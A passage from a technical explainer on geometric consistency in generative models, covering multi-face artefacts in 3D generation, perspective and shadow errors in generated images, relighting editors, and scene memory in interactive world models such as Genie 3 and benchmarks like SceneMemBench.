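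Shi and colleagues partly blame imperfect camera labels for the failure of the one-view version. They don't elaborate, but one possible reason is that 3D artists don't all make their objects face the same way, so an azimuth of 180 degrees may show the back of one dog and the front of another. Four views at right angles still have to show four different sides, whichever way the dog faces. Even with perfect labels, separate views could disagree. An eagle might look straight ahead in one picture and turn its head in another, with its body at the correct angle in both.

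In a comparison of five text-to-3D systems on 40 prompts, people chose MVDream's object 78 per cent of the time. But MVDream's pictures were only 256 pixels wide, half the width of the original model's, and their lighting and textures resembled those of the training renders. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that MVDream can fail on prompts with several objects, partly because there are few 3D training scenes of that kind. Zero-1-to-3 also learned from rendered objects, but it produces each view separately.

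### Faces on the back of the head

Some GANs also build a 3D representation before rendering a picture, and they can develop extra faces. *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced EG3D, which learned to generate heads from single photographs of different people. The program estimated the camera position for each photograph, and the discriminator received this position along with the picture.

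EG3D stores a head on three flat grids of numbers, called a tri-plane. To find the colour and density at a point (x, y, z), it looks up the point's projection on each grid and adds the results:

F(x, y, z) = F₁(x, y) + F₂(x, z) + F₃(y, z)

A small network turns the sum into a colour and a density, which the renderer uses to produce the image. The photographs came from the FFHQ collection and were mostly frontal. Even from the front, some heads had the wrong shape, with hollow eye sockets that made the eyes seem to follow the camera. Chan and colleagues point out that the pictures were still consistent with each other because they correctly showed the hollow shape.

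*PanoHead* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2023) aims to generate heads that look right from behind. Most of FFHQ's 70,000 faces are within 60 degrees of the front, so the researchers added 19,000 pictures from the side and back. Even after they retrained EG3D on the larger collection, it still put a mirrored face on the back of the head.

The remaining cause is that the formula uses the same value of F₁ for the tip of the nose and a point directly behind it on the back of the head, because both have the same x and y. The other two grids could make up for this, but the network had fewer good pictures of the backs of heads to learn from and tended to reuse the features of the face. PanoHead replaces each grid with a stack of three at different depths, so the nose and the back of the head can use different values. In the examples, this largely removed the mirrored faces.

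The change barely affected FID, the usual quality score. In versions that also separated the head from the background, the FID of views from behind was 44.1 with single grids and 44.0 with stacks. FID compares statistics over thousands of pictures, so a fault can be obvious in each picture and still have little effect on the score.

PanoHead still produced some extra faces, which *SphereHead* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces to two causes. Some faces copied the person's features, expression and glasses exactly, which pointed to shared numbers in the grids. Others looked like a different person, so sharing couldn't explain them. Li and colleagues attribute these to the training, which used many good pictures of faces but fewer of the backs of heads, and in which the discriminator gave more weight to whether a picture looked real than to whether it matched the camera's viewpoint. A convincing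 face in the wrong place could therefore score better than a poor back of a head.

They fixed the two problems separately. To stop the sharing, they stored the head in spherical coordinates, in which the front and back have different angles. They also gave the discriminator real photographs with the wrong camera positions and trained it to reject these pairs, so a real photograph of a face labelled "from behind" counted as a fake. The researchers report that the new coordinates eliminated the mirrored faces, and that the two changes together left far fewer faults than PanoHead had.

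### Systems trained on 3D objects

Many newer systems generate a 3D object directly, after training on 3D assets. A training example might be a whole dog with one head and one tail, so the typical dog in the training data has a single face, regardless of how people usually photograph dogs. *MOC-3D* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TRELLIS, a system of this type, as fast and good at complex shapes, but heavily dependent on what its 3D training data covers. The paper describes a similar limitation in MVDream, which works well for common objects but can produce extra faces when a prompt is abstract or unlike its training data.

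Score distillation remains in use because it can draw on the much wider range of subjects in image collections, but it still has the Janus problem. To address this, Fan and colleagues add a penalty that applies when the back of an object resembles its front more than its side does. The penalty works only for things with a clear front, such as people and animals.

*JanusMesh* (2026) tested TRELLIS on an object meant to look like one thing from the front and another from the back. TRELLIS produced a generic shape that resembled neither. Such an object is very different from ordinary 3D assets, so the failure fits Fan and colleagues' point about coverage. The test didn't measure how often TRELLIS adds an unwanted face to an ordinary dog.

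*HumanNOVA* (2026) builds a 3D person from one photograph, and its rotating videos are generally free of extra faces. The paper attributes this to modeling the whole person in 3D, while some other methods generate the front and back separately and then merge them. That can't be the full explanation, because DreamFusion also kept the whole object in a single 3D representation. HumanNOVA also trained on people seen from several cameras, and its shapes were less accurate without some of that data.

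## Shadows, vanishing points and changes of lighting

Most of the errors described so far show up when someone compares two views, but a single picture can also break the rules of geometry. A game engine applies the same projection to every edge of a building and computes every shadow from the same stored light, so the edges and shadows in one frame are automatically consistent. An image generator does neither, so it has to learn from photographs how a window on the left of a picture constrains a window on the right.

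### Two checks with a ruler

Parallel lines that recede from the camera meet at one point in the picture, their vanishing point. This follows from the earlier rule for perspective, x' = fX/Z. Suppose a line runs in the direction (a, b, c), where c is the part that points away from the camera. At a large distance t along the line, X is roughly ta and Z is roughly tc, so x' approaches fa/c. This value doesn't depend on where the line starts, so all lines with the same direction approach the same point. If the lines are level, that point is on the horizon.

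For example, a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels might view a wall that starts 5 metres to the right and 20 metres away, and runs 1 metre to the left for every 2 metres of depth. Measured in pixels from the centre of the picture, the wall's vanishing point is at (−500, 0). A roof edge 6 metres above the camera goes from (250, 300) to (−125, 150) as its depth doubles, and a ledge 2 metres above the camera goes from (250, 100) to (−125, 50). Both lines reach (−500, 0) when extended. If a generator draws the far end of the ledge 20 pixels too high, an error few people would notice at a glance, the two lines cross at (−375, 50), which is 50 pixels above the horizon.

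Shadows have a similar rule. Light travels in straight lines, so the lamp, the top of an object and the shadow of that top lie on one line in space, and an ideal lens shows a straight line as straight. In the picture, a line from the tip of the shadow through the top of the object must therefore pass through the lamp or the sun, even if that is outside the frame. (If the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet below the horizon instead, at the point opposite the sun.)

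Suppose the same camera is 1.6 metres above level ground and the sun is straight ahead, at (0, 500) in the picture. Two poles, each 2 metres tall, then appear as follows:

| | Top of the pole | Tip of its shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Pole 3 metres to the right, 10 metres away | (300, 40) | (500, −267) |
| Pole 2 metres to the left, 8 metres away | (−250, 50) | (−500, −400) |

Both lines pass through the sun. The shadows are parallel on the ground, but in the picture one points down and to the right and the other down and to the left. Shadows can therefore point in different directions in a picture and still be correct. If the sun is outside the frame, the check needs at least three objects, because two lines nearly always cross somewhere.

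### Classifiers that see only geometry

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues automatically searched a very large number of pictures for geometric errors. They used software to caption real photographs of rooms and streets, then gave the captions to SDXL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α, four generators of the time.

Ordinary detectors can recognise generated pictures from faint pixel patterns unrelated to geometry. To rule these patterns out, the researchers trained such a detector on photographs and Kandinsky-generated pictures, then built their hardest tests from the pictures it classified wrongly or with low confidence. The detector was about 97 per cent accurate on indoor pictures. Of 315,000 generated indoor pictures, it classified 13,840 with low confidence and 5,756 wrongly as photographs, about 6 per cent in total.

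They then trained three more classifiers on information extracted from each picture rather than on the picture itself. The first received a perspective field, which is another network's estimate of which way is up at each pixel and how far above or below the horizon that pixel's line of sight points. The second received only the straight line segments in the picture, and the third only the outlines of objects and their shadows.

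The paper reports accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a classifier gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the pictures the ordinary detector was unsure about, its AUC was about 0.5. The classifier using line segments reached 0.82 on indoor pictures, and the one using perspective fields reached 0.84 on outdoor pictures.

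The classifiers were trained only on Kandinsky's pictures, but they also worked on most of the other generators. For indoor scenes, the classifiers that used perspective fields and line segments both had AUCs above 0.84 on SDXL and PixArt-α. The shadow classifier scored 0.70 on SDXL and 0.84 on PixArt-α. The method also worked on DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but it detected DeepFloyd IF's pictures reliably only after training on examples of them.

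On a hard set of indoor SDXL pictures, the line-segment classifier identified 87 per cent as generated and the shadow classifier identified 65 per cent. Only 2 per cent of the pictures were missed by all three classifiers. These percentages don't count real photographs wrongly flagged as generated, so they make the method look better than the AUCs do.

### A detectable difference need not be a visible error

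A classifier can separate generated pictures from photographs without detecting mistakes. If a generator drew correct rooms with slightly fewer shelves than real ones, counting lines would help to detect them. Sarkar and colleagues tested this using only simple statistics, such as the number and average length of the lines and the number of shadows, and got AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75. The full classifiers did better, so these statistics don't explain the whole result, but those classifiers could also have used subtler statistical differences that aren't mistakes.

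This objection applies especially to perspective fields. The angles above and below the horizon were distributed differently in the generated pictures and the photographs, which could just mean that the generated pictures tend to have different camera tilts. If so, the classifier might flag a game engine's geometrically perfect frame because the camera was at an unusual angle. The failure on DeepFloyd also suggests that the classifiers partly learned features specific to particular generators, since a test for broken perspective should work on any generator.

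Heat maps of the regions that most influenced each decision often highlighted real faults, such as a distorted window blind and a coffee table with its shadow on the wrong side. The researchers describe some other highlighted faults as plausible but hard to check. Several of their examples are shadows that point in different directions, but this can happen in a correct picture, as with the two poles or in a room with more than one lamp. The researchers did not draw the lines by hand because that would be too slow for so many pictures. The results therefore show that the geometry of these generators' pictures differed from that of photographs, but not what share of the pictures contained an error that a person could confirm with a ruler.

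### Tests of newer generators

Sarkar and colleagues suspected that more training data alone would not fix the problem and that generators would need a different structure. Later tests use other methods, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

Later models still made errors with vanishing points. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings by DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, and a frame from OpenAI's video generator Sora, in which parallel edges don't converge on a single vanishing point. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models fail. The paper's remedy is a version of Stable Diffusion trained on about 50,000 views of London with known vanishing points. A user draws where the edges of a building should go, and the model repaints the strip between the old and new outlines. The user therefore supplies the correct geometry,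 which a game engine gets from its stored scene.

The evidence on shadows is more favourable. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each of 458 real photographs. They then had AI image editors add a shadow without specifying its direction, so the only clues were in the rest of the scene. A separate AI model classified the new shadow as pointing left, down or right, so guessing would score 33 per cent.

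| Editor | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 79.7% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.0% |
| GPT Image 2 | 73.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 61.0% |

The model that read the directions was right for only 87 per cent of the true shadows, so the editors may be better than the table suggests. Three people judged the direction of FLUX.1 Kontext's shadows without knowing the right answer, and they found that 86 per cent matched it. Other volunteers, who saw a sample of the photographs without the shadow and had to say where it would fall, also scored 86 per cent. The editor therefore seems to be about as good as a person at getting the rough direction right. But a shadow that points roughly the right way can still have the wrong length or shape, and adding one shadow to a real photograph is easier than generating a whole street with consistent shadows.

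Ordinary detectors are worse at recognising pictures from recent generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compared twelve detectors, and all of them scored lower on GPT Image 2 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best one fell from 100 to 85. None of them looks specifically at geometry, so the drop doesn't show whether GPT Image 2 gets vanishing points right.

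### Depth and size in generated video

A video gives more evidence than a still because it shows the same object at several distances. In *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World* (2025), Chang, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 80,000 real clips and 80,000 clips from Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator. Each generated clip started from the first frame of a real one, so that the network could not tell them apart by subject. Like Sarkar's classifiers, the network received derived measurements. The three sets covered the appearance of each frame, the movement of pixels between frames, and the estimated depth of each pixel. The network outputs its confidence that a clip is real, from 0 to 1.

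With all three kinds of measurement combined, real videos averaged almost exactly 1. Sora and Kling 2.1 both averaged 0.89, and Luma 1.6 averaged 0.51. The gap between real videos and Kling 2.1 was smaller on depth alone (0.84 versus 0.76).

The objection to Sarkar's classifiers also applies to this score, which measures resemblance to real video and does not count broken rules. Chang and colleagues therefore compared it with two outside measures. They tried to build a 3D model from each clip, which works well only if the frames agree with one another, and asked people how realistic the clips looked. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the quality of the 3D model and 0.65 with the human ratings. The depth score, the part of the test closest to geometry, was the least reliable, with correlations of only 0.31 and 0.35.

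Wu, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency*, test a rule directly. By the earlier rule, an object's height in the picture is h = fH/Z, so for a rigid object and a fixed lens

h × Z = f × H = constant

The earlier 1.8-metre person was 600 pixels tall at 3 metres and 150 pixels tall at 12 metres, so pixel height multiplied by distance is 1,800 in both cases. The researchers used software to outline an object in each frame and estimate its depth, then measured how far the logarithm of the product differed from its value in the first frames. An error of 0.07 means a drift of about 7 per cent.

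Real clips had an average error of 0.07. The best of six video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.23, or about 26 per cent. Google's Veo 3.1 averaged 0.75 and Sora 1.68, although a few extreme clips account for much of Sora's figure. HunyuanVideo's error was 0.06 when an object moved straight towards or away from the camera, but 5.38 when something partly hid the object, which would mean that the product changed by a factor of more than 200. The outlining or depth software probably failed on some of those clips, a risk that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, seven computer vision experts who rated the clips ranked the generators in the same order as the full test, which also covers smoothness of motion and rigidity.

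### Where relighting models get their pairs

Relighting means changing the light in an existing picture. To learn this, a model needs pairs of pictures that differ only in their lighting, which ordinary photographs rarely provide. Between two photographs of the same town square, for example, the camera, the people and the clouds will all have moved, and neither file records the position or brightness of the lamps.

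For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026), Küchler, Feiden and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, each with a visible lamp first on and then off. Each pair took about five minutes and 36 exposures. Some laboratories use a light stage, a rig that surrounds a subject with many lamps and switches them on one at a time. The measurements are accurate, but the subject is usually a single object rather than a room. Most researchers who need full scenes use computer graphics, since a renderer can change the light while keeping everything else fixed. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 12,000 synthetic interiors, with the contribution of each light stored separately.

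*LightLab* (2025) combines a small set of real pairs with many renders, and gets more out of each pair by using the fact that light adds up. If a sensor records a patch of wall as 20 with the lamp off and 50 with it on, the lamp contributes 30. At half brightness, the same patch would measure 20 + 15 = 35. More generally,

new picture = a × picture with the lamp off + c × (picture with the lamp on − picture with the lamp off)

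Here *a* sets the strength of the other lights, and *c* sets the lamp's brightness and colour. Two photographs can therefore produce any number of training examples. The method needs raw sensor values, because the processing in an ordinary photograph file stops the light values from adding correctly. It can't move the lamp, so the shadows stay in the same places in every picture made from a pair, and a model has to learn from other examples how shadows shift. People preferred LightLab's results to those of earlier methods.

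IC-Light, a relighting system from 2025, applies the same principle during training, by requiring that an object's appearances under two separate lights add up to its appearance under both together. Nvidia's DiffusionRenderer, also from 2025, first estimates the shape and materials of the surfaces in a video, then uses those estimates to generate the frames under new lighting. This method is closer to a game engine's, though a neural network still produces the final picture.

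### Switching on a lamp

Küchler and colleagues used their pairs to test six general image editors, none of them built specifically for relighting. Each editor had to switch the lamp on in one photograph of a pair and off in the other. An editor may reasonably choose a brighter bulb or a different exposure from the real photograph, so the score ignores both. It divides the edited picture by the original, pixel by pixel, to isolate the change in light, and does the same with the real pair. It then puts both results on a common scale:

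scaled value = (value − median) / typical distance from the median

The error is the average difference between the two scaled results, so a perfect edit scores 0. The table leaves out each editor's worst 20 per cent of pictures, because some editors occasionally made a different change from the one requested.

| Editor | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 0.77 |
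| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 1.57 | 1.30 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.89 |

The best editors cast new shadows and add reflections very well. All six editors did worse in parts of the room that received little light from the lamp. FLUX.2 Max switched off a lamp but left the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast. This would be impossible in an engine that recomputes shadows from the lights that are on. None of the editors correctly lit a glass cabinet full of glasses, where light bounces off and passes through many surfaces. Real-time game engines also simplify this kind of light.

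The shape of the lamp also mattered. In a smaller test that kept all the pictures, Nano Banana Pro's error was 1.2 for switching on a round bulb and 3.6 for switching on a light bar. For switching the light bar off, the error was only 0.8. The original photograph already showed where the bar's light fell when the task was to switch it off, but the editor had to predict the pattern to switch it on. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from missing information about the lamp.

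AI judges rank these editors differently. *PICABench* (2025), which uses such judges to assess physical realism, puts GPT Image 1.5 first in most categories, according to Küchler and colleagues, whose own ranking puts it joint last. They also showed two AI models a real photograph and an edited one and asked which had the more realistic lighting. When FLUX.2 Max had made the edit, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real photograph only 25 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 only 28 per cent. Morita and colleagues found a similar weakness with shadows. Given one picture with a correct shadow and one with the shadow reversed, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. The editors in that study drew shadows in the right direction more reliably than the AI judges noticed wrong ones.

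## Turning away and looking back in interactive world models

The editors in the lighting tests changed one picture at a time. An interactive world model generates about 20 pictures a second while a user walks and looks around, so it does the job of a game engine. The two differ, for example, when the user looks at a door, turns away and looks back. An engine redraws the door from its stored coordinates. To draw the same door again, a model that only generates frames still needs access to the earlier frames or to something computed from them.

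### One frame after another

These models are usually autoregressive, which means that each new frame depends on the ones before it. In the simplest version, the model samples the next frame from

p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here x stands for the frames and aₜ for the user's latest action, such as a step forward or a left turn. The k past frames that the network receives are its context.

Suppose k is 64 and the model runs at 20 frames a second, so the context covers 3.2 seconds. A user looks at a green door, then faces the opposite wall for five seconds. By the time the user turns back, no frame in the context shows the door. If the opposite wall looks like part of an old farmhouse, the model will probably generate a farmhouse door, but nothing in its input indicates that the door was green.

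The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described an early playable model that created a new world whenever the player looked up at the sky or down at the ground. A likely reason is that a context full of sky contains almost no information about the place below.

A longer context helps but takes more computation. One minute at 20 frames a second is 1,200 frames, almost 19 times as many as a 64-frame context holds, and a model running in real time at that rate has a twentieth of a second to produce each new frame. Developers therefore compress old frames, keep only some of them, or look up the ones that overlap with the requested view.

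The second problem is drift, the build-up of small errors from frame to frame. The past frames usually come from real recordings during training, but in use they are the model's own output, so any mistake becomes part of the input for the next frame. If every frame came out 1 per cent brighter than the one before, a wall would be 2.7 times as bright as it should be after 100 frames, or five seconds. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's page about its world model Genie 3, gives this growth of errors as the reason generating a world interactively is harder than generating a whole video.

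An engine normally avoids both problems because it computes each frame from the scene state, not from the previous frame. In a world model, a wrong door can have at least three causes. The door may have dropped out of the context, drift may have degraded its appearance, or the camera may have turned by the wrong amount, so that it shows a different part of the wall.

### A neural network that imitates DOOM

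In 2024, Dani Valevski and colleagues at Google presented GameNGen, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to predict the next frame of the 1993 shooting game DOOM. It learned from recordings of an automatic player and ran at 20 frames a second on a single chip. It predicted each frame from the previous 64, as in the example above. To limit drift, the researchers added noise to the past frames during training and gave the network the noise level, so that it learned to correct flawed input.

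Ten people watched pairs of short clips, one from the real game and one from GameNGen, and judged which was real. They chose correctly 58 per cent of the time when the clips lasted 1.6 seconds and 60 per cent when they lasted 3.2 seconds, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The clips were no longer than GameNGen's context, so they couldn't show what happens when a player comes back to a room after half a minute.

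Some information did last longer than three seconds. DOOM displays the player's health and ammunition at the bottom of the screen, so every frame carries these numbers into the next, but nothing on the screen shows a monster behind the player.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

GameNGen imitated one game, while Google's Genie models generate many kinds of places from a description. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), Genie 2 retained things for about 10 seconds after they left the view and was too slow to run in real time. Genie 3, from August 2025, runs at 20 to 24 frames a second with images 720 pixels high. In a Google demonstration described in heise online's *Genie 3*, a character paints on a wall and turns away, and the paint is still in the same place when she looks back.

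Google DeepMind says the environments stay "largely consistent for several minutes", but that the model can retain changes caused by a user's actions for up to a minute. Both can be true, since a street may still look like the same street after paint that a user put on a wall has disappeared. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reports on a Google talk at a game developers' conference, where the company said the worlds begin to lose consistency after about a minute because of limited memory.

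Google lists other limits. Genie 3 supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. It can't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, and text is often legible only if it was in the description. In January 2026, Google opened a prototype based on the model to some of its paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and lets users change a running scene by typing. *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts the maximum session length at roughly two minutes, up from one. This limit does not measure how long the model can keep an object that has left the view.

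Google combines Genie 4 with two of its Gemini models. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one helps to anchor appearance and behaviour, while the other monitors the incoming frames, plans steps and checks whether they have happened. The second model can detect that a requested dragon hasn't appeared, but it is less clear whether it also helps to keep a tower the same shape. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that longer sessions still contain noticeable visual errors. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift during longer sessions, navigation or complex edits.

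Popular AI collects several possible examples that viewers found in Google's own footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round within about 11 seconds and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet although the prompt specified that he had none. These few clips don't establish how often such changes occur. Google also shortened the sequences, so more than 11 seconds may have passed between the two views of the tower. The change doesn't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space, because Google hasn't published enough about how the model works.

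Only selected testers could use Genie 4 when Google announced it, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Genie 3 has been available for longer, and outsiders have measured how well it recovers a scene.

### Four ways to look back

In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a game engine to check world models. They recorded 600 camera paths through 33 scenes in Unreal Engine, including ruins, streets, a railway station and a chemical plant. Nothing in the scenes moves and the lighting is fixed. Since the engine stores each scene, it can render the correct picture for any camera position.

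The paths return to a part of the scene in four ways:

- **Reversed rotation.** The camera turns 90 or 180 degrees on the spot, then turns back the way it came.
- **Full rotation.** The camera turns all the way round on the spot until it faces its starting direction again.
- **Forward and look back.** The camera looks all around, moves 18 to 26 metres forward, then turns round to face the place it came from.
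- **New-viewpoint revisit.** The camera looks all around, moves to another place while a chosen target is out of view, then turns towards the target.

The two rotations end at a view the camera has already had, which Si and colleagues call a seen view. The other two end at a novel view, which shows a place the camera has seen only from other positions.

A system could in principle reproduce a view it has already shown by replaying an old frame, but this doesn't work for a new view. For example, if the viewer moves from 24 metres away from a statue to 8, the statue should appear three times as tall. The model has to enlarge the statue, shift it correctly against the background, and draw anything it used to hide. A game engine can render old and new views equally easily.

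Novel views can also include surfaces that no earlier frame showed. Someone who walks past a parked van and looks back sees its other end. If the model draws the wrong doors there, the error isn't a loss of information, because that end of the van was never in view before.

### Giving every model the same past

If two models each generate a whole walk, they may end up in different places, and their images may degrade by different amounts. To separate memory from these other errors, Si and colleagues used a method they call continued rollout. Each model receives the engine's frames for almost the whole path through whatever memory system it normally uses. It then generates only the final turn, about three seconds long, and a program compares its last frame with the engine's.

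The researchers tested six models whose trained weights are public. I use two of their six measures here. For subject similarity, a network called DINOv2 converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the program calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For depth error, another network estimates the depth d at every pixel in both pictures:

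depth error = average of |d_engine − s × d_model| / d_engine

The factor s puts the two sets of depths on a common scale. If a wall is 10 metres away in the engine's picture and 7 metres away in the model's after scaling, its error is 0.3. Both depths are estimated from single pictures, so the error measures how well the two estimates agree rather than how well they match the true geometry.

A model might produce a plausible ruin without using the old frames, simply because the latest frame shows other ruins. On 48 of the paths, Si and colleagues compared the models' results when they had the full history, only its last two seconds, or only its final frame. Matrix-Game 3's subject similarity was 0.83 with the full history and 0.56 with either shorter version. All six models scored higher on this measure with the full history than with the final frame alone.

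In one scene, the researchers also hid the target in the early frames and measured the similarity of that part of the final picture. For Matrix-Game 3.5, a later version, the similarity fell from 0.79 to about zero. When they hid an equally large area elsewhere, it was 0.80. Although it comes from a single scene, this is good evidence that the model was using those particular parts of the early frames.

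The next table compares the final frames from both kinds of task with the engine's picture from the camera position the path specified.

| | Subject similarity, seen | Subject similarity, novel | Depth error, seen | Depth error, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
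| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

On average, novel views were harder on all six measures. HY-WorldPlay is an exception. Its depth error was about the same for both kinds of view, and only its subject similarity differed clearly between them.

HY-WorldPlay may still handle seen views better than novel ones. In one example, it drew the right archway, steps and walls, but its camera seems to have stopped about 24 degrees short of the starting direction. When the researchers compared its seen views with the best-matching engine frame from nearby directions, its depth error fell from 0.47 to 0.21. Much of the error in its seen views therefore came from turning by the wrong amount rather than from losing the scene. The researchers didn't search for better matches in the novel views, because the pictures can differ too much for reliable matching.

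The histories before the final turn were also shorter for seen views (3.5 to 8.5 seconds) than for novel ones (17 to 33 seconds). Part of the difference in results could therefore come from having to use older frames, and the benchmark can't measure how quickly a model loses a scene over time.

Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that any movement to another place causes the problem. They added 80 paths on which the camera travels some distance and returns to an earlier view, for example by going forward 20 metres and back. The average depth error on these paths was 0.25, lower than for the rotations. However, if the camera faced the same way throughout, part of the scene may have stayed in view, which would make these paths easier.

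The size of the change in viewpoint has a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped the new-viewpoint paths by the angle between the old and new lines of sight to the target. Five of the six models had lower subject similarity at about 135 degrees than at about 45, but most of the drops were small (from 0.79 to 0.73 for Matrix-Game 3), and some models did better at 90 degrees than at 45.

### Letting the model generate the whole walk

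In the second part of the benchmark, called full rollout, each model receives one starting picture, a description and a list of actions, and generates everything else. This is closer to real use, since users don't start with 20 seconds of perfect frames from Unreal Engine. There are 60 cases, 15 for each way of looking back. The test covers the same six models, plus Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, which are available only as web services.

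The models can end up in different places, so there is no exact reference picture to compare their output with. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received the first frame, the final frame and a description of the intended camera move, and gave three scores from 0 to 1. The subject score measures whether the two frames show the same specific place. The appearance score covers colours, materials and detail, and the geometry score covers layout, perspective and which objects hide others.

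| | Subject, seen | Subject, novel | Appearance, seen | Appearance, novel | Geometry, seen | Geometry, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.853 | 0.650 | 0.820 | 0.520 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.907 | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.433 | 0.680 | 0.383 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.367 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.683 | 0.243 | 0.503 | 0.130 | 0.533 | 0.130 |

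Genie 3 had the highest average on all six scores. Its lead over HY-WorldPlay on subject is small enough that the choice of cases could explain it, but its leads on appearance and geometry are harder to explain that way. Genie 3's geometry score drops the most from seen to novel views. It often returns to recognisably the same place but with the parts in the wrong arrangement. Si and colleagues also show two cases in which it returned to a completely different scene.

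Not every model did worse on novel views. LingBot-World v2 scored higher on subject for novel views (0.413) than for seen ones (0.390). A model that already fails to reproduce a familiar view when it returns to it has little room to score lower on a new one.

Scores also differed greatly between camera paths, which the averages don't show. When the camera turned away and came back the same way, HY-WorldPlay scored 0.973 on geometry, higher than Genie 3's 0.887. When the camera turned full circle, HY-WorldPlay's score fell to 0.387 and Genie 3's only to 0.753. All six open models did worse on all three scores when the camera turned full circle.

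One possible reason is that turning errors add up over a full turn but cancel when the camera turns away and back. If a model turns the camera 80 degrees whenever it should turn 90, turning away and back still returns it to its starting direction, but four turns in the same direction leave it 40 degrees short. The end of a full turn also has to match the starting view, so the model must stop generating new surroundings and reproduce what was already there. The scores don't measure these two difficulties separately.

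Genie 3 did worst when walking forward and looking back, with a geometry score of 0.300, against 0.740 for the other kind of novel view. The parked van problem may partly explain this, since the first and last frames face in opposite directions and have few surfaces in common. Gemini, the judge, was also least reliable on these cases. When two people compared 240 pairs of results, Gemini agreed with them on the look-back cases only 62 per cent of the time for geometry and 58 per cent for appearance, compared with 76 to 80 per cent over all cases, depending on the score.

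Google makes both Gemini and Genie 3. The published agreement figures combine all the models, so they wouldn't show whether Gemini is biased toward Google's own. I know of no evidence that it is, but adding a second judge from another company would be an easy way to check.

### Good with recorded frames, poor with its own

Matrix-Game 3.5 had the lowest depth error on novel views among the six models in the part of the benchmark that supplies the engine's frames. But when it generated the whole walk in the other part, it scored 0.130 on geometry for novel views, and only Zing-World 0.5 did worse among the eight models.

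The model estimates the depth of its past frames and stores pieces of them at positions in three-dimensional space. Frames from Unreal Engine are clean and have exact camera positions, but the frames the model generates itself are imperfect. If a wall is already bent when the model stores it, or the stored camera position is slightly off, the model could later retrieve the wrong shape or put the right one in the wrong place. This would explain the gap, but Si and colleagues didn't test it. They attribute such differences more generally to errors in following the path and to the gradual deterioration of the picture.

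The model could still return to its starting view after turning away and back, scoring 0.893 on geometry even when it generated everything, but it scored 0.173 after a full turn. The pattern was similar when the researchers started the models from 25 videos they had filmed by hand in real places. Matrix-Game 3.5 scored 0.83 on geometry for seen views, the highest of the six open models, and 0.05 for novel ones. The second figure is rough because there were only 11 novel cases, but the drop isn't limited to computer-generated scenes.

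Good geometry didn't guarantee the right content either, since a picture can show the wrong building at the right size and in the right place. On novel views with the engine's history, Matrix-Game 3.5 had a lower depth error than Matrix-Game 3 (0.44 against 0.51) but a much lower subject similarity (0.57 against 0.75).

It is hard to name a single best model from these results because the ranking depends on whether the history is clean, whether the camera retraces its steps, and whether a wrong turn counts as a failure of memory. The full walk is the more relevant test for someone who wants to play in a generated world, but it mixes too many faults together for a researcher trying to improve the memory.

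### Things that change while nobody is looking

Nothing moves in SceneMemBench, so an exact copy of the old scene is always the right answer. Real scenes can change while out of view, as when a candle burns down. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 clips in which the camera films something changing, turns away while the change continues, and comes back. Of these, 196 show animated objects in varied scenes made with Unreal Engine. The other 164 are indoor recordings of processes such as pouring powder, which depend on material properties that game engines don't model accurately.

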